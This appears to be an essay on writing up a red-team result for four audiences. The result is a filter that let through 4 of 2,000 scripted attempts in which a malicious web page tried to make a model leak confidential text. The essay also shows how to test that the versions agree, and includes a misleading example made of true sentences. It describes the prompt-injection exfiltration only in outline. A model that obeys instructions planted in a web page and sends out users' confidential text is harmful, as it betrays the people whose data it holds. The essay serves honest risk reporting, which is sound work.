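Suppose a safety case puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in ten million per year, reviewers are 95% confident in the argument, and the risk would be one in 1,000 per year if the argument were wrong. The overall risk is then about one in 20,000 per year, about 500 times the safety case's figure. Almost all of it comes from the 5% chance that the argument is wrong. A board that heard only "95% confident" and "one in ten million" would probably miss this.

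The writer has a measured failure rate for the filter but no good basis for an overall confidence figure, so none of the four versions gives one.

### The four versions

For the technical reviewer:

> C1.2 fails. From 5 to 9 January, version 4.2's outgoing filter (default settings, English pages) let out a page or more of pasted text in 4 of 2,000 scripted attempts, or 0.2% (exact 95% interval 0.05% to 0.51%). The failures came from four of the 20 groups of attempts. If attempts are independent, 50 of them have a 9.5% chance of causing at least one leak (95% interval 2.7% to 22.6%). We did not test attackers who adapt, and they could succeed more often. Outsiders might succeed less often, because our testers knew the filter's rules. Browsing should stay off until a repaired filter stops all of 2,000 new attempts and lets nothing out during ten days of testing by outsiders who are free to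 adapt. The logs are in E4.

For the board committee:

> We ask you to accept management's decision to keep web browsing off. In January, version 4.2's filter failed to stop 4 of 2,000 scripted attempts to send out a page or more of confidential text. We tested only English pages and default settings. At that rate, an attacker who made 50 attempts against each of our 300 customers would get text from about 29 of them (8 to 68), and could get more by adapting the attempts. The head of sales objects that our testers knew the filter's rules and criminals would not. Browsing stays off until a repaired filter stops 2,000 new attempts and then withstands ten days of attacks by outside testers who are free to adapt their methods. Waiting costs about $30,000 a month.

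For the data protection regulator, which had asked about the feature:

> You asked whether web browsing could expose personal data. It could, so no customer has access to it. From 5 to 9 January 2027, we made 2,000 scripted attempts to extract invented text from version 4.2, using English pages and default settings. The filter missed 4 attempts (0.2%, 95% interval 0.05% to 0.51%), and each exposed at least a page of text. At that rate, 50 independent attempts have a 9.5% chance of at least one success (2.7% to 22.6%). An attacker who adapts could succeed more often, though an outsider might succeed less often because our testers knew the filter's rules. We will keep browsing off until a repaired filter stops 2,000 new attempts and outside testers who are free to adapt have tried for ten days without success.

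For the public:

> We are not turning on web browsing yet. A malicious web page could try to make our model send your confidential text to a stranger. We tested the filter meant to prevent this, using version 4.2, standard settings, English pages and a fixed list of attempts. It failed in 4 of 2,000 attempts, and each failure leaked at least a page of text. At that rate, someone who made 50 attempts would have about a 1 in 10 chance of getting any text out, and a better chance if they learned as they went. Our testers knew the filter's rules, so a real attacker might succeed less often. We will keep browsing off until a repaired filter stops 2,000 new attempts and outside experts, who can change tactics, have tried for ten days to get past it and failed.

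Each version opens with what its reader has to do or wants to know. The reviewer is checking a claim, so the first sentence of that version gives the claim's label and the result. The committee has to accept or reject a decision, the regulator asked a question, and customers mainly want to know whether they will get browsing.

Only the reviewer learns that the failures came from four groups, because that helps them judge whether the attempts were independent. The label E4 refers to the logs, which the reviewer can open but the other readers probably can't.

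The committee gets the risk as a number of customers because it oversees the company's whole exposure, not a single account. This number comes from the same calculation as the 9.5%. As in any board paper, the committee also gets the cost of waiting. It is told the role of the person who objects so that it can question that person. The cost would not help the reviewer decide whether C1.2 holds, and in the regulator's version it might look like a plea for leniency.

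The regulator's version refers to "personal data" because that is what the regulator protects. It includes the year because someone may read it long afterwards. It also includes the fact that the text was invented, since the regulator would otherwise have to ask whether the test itself had exposed anyone's data. Both intervals are there so the regulator's statisticians can check them.

The public version explains the danger, which the other readers already know about. It replaces "independent" and "adapt" with ordinary words, and rounds 9.5% to "about a 1 in 10 chance". It avoids "would succeed about 1 time in 10", which could be misread as five successes in 50 attempts. Leaving out the intervals makes the figure look more certain than it is, but this does little harm while nobody has browsing. The company can link to the regulator's version for anyone who wants the intervals.

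### Checking that the versions agree

Someone who has worked on all four versions can't easily judge any of them, because they will fill in what one version omits from their memory of the others. The check therefore needs one person per version who has read nothing else about the finding. Each of them answers five questions in writing:

1. What has the company concluded?
2. Which system did it test, and under what conditions?
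3. What could still go wrong? If 100 attackers each made 50 attempts, how many would succeed?
4. What is the best argument against the company's conclusion?
5. What would make the company change its decision?

The writer compares the answers with the sheet. The answers can differ in detail, but everyone should come away with the same decision and a similar estimate of the risk. The third answer has to be a number because, as the climate studies found, two people can agree on a phrase and mean different things by it. It should be around 10, with some allowance for attackers who adapt. The writer should also convert the figures back to a common form. In these versions, 29 of 300 customers, 9.5% and "about 1 in 10" are all close to 10%.

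This version would fail the check:

> We have completed our largest test yet of web browsing security. Our filter blocked 99.8% of 2,000 attempts to steal confidential text. Our testers knew the filter's rules, an advantage that real attackers would not have. No customer has ever lost text through web browsing. Our engineers are strengthening the filter, and outside experts will test it before launch.

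Every sentence is true. The earlier test used only 500 pages, the filter did stop 1,996 attempts, and no customer has lost text through browsing because no customer has ever had it. If a lawyer checked each sentence against the evidence, the whole paragraph would pass. A reader's answers would still differ from the sheet on all five items:

| Item | What the sheet says | What a reader would probably answer |
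|---|---|---|
| Claim | The filter is not good enough, so browsing stays off | The filter works, and browsing will launch soon |
| Scope | Version 4.2, default settings, English pages, scripted attempts | Web browsing in general |
| Residual risk | About 10 of 100 attackers who each made 50 attempts would succeed, and more if they adapted | Almost none would, since the filter blocks 99.8% |
| Strongest objection | Real attackers might do worse than the testers, so the company may be too cautious | None; the testers' advantage appears as another reason to trust the filter |
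| Conditions for reversal | No failures in 2,000 new attempts or in ten days of outside testing | Outside experts will run a test, whatever the result |

All five versions mention the testers' knowledge of the filter. In the four honest ones, it is a reason to doubt that browsing must stay off. In the misleading one, it makes a reassuring result look even better, because the reader never learns that the company decided against a launch. Checking only whether each fact was present would not have revealed this difference.

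To fix the misleading version, the writer has to begin with the decision to keep browsing off. Adding "4 attempts got through" at the end would still leave the reader expecting a launch. The writer then needs a new reader to check the rewrite, because the first one now knows what was missing.

Agreement between the versions doesn't prove that the sheet is right. If the testers had miscounted the failures, all four versions would repeat the mistake and the check would find nothing. The head of the red team should therefore sign the sheet before anyone drafts from it, and whoever later corrects a figure should change the sheet first and then every version that uses it.
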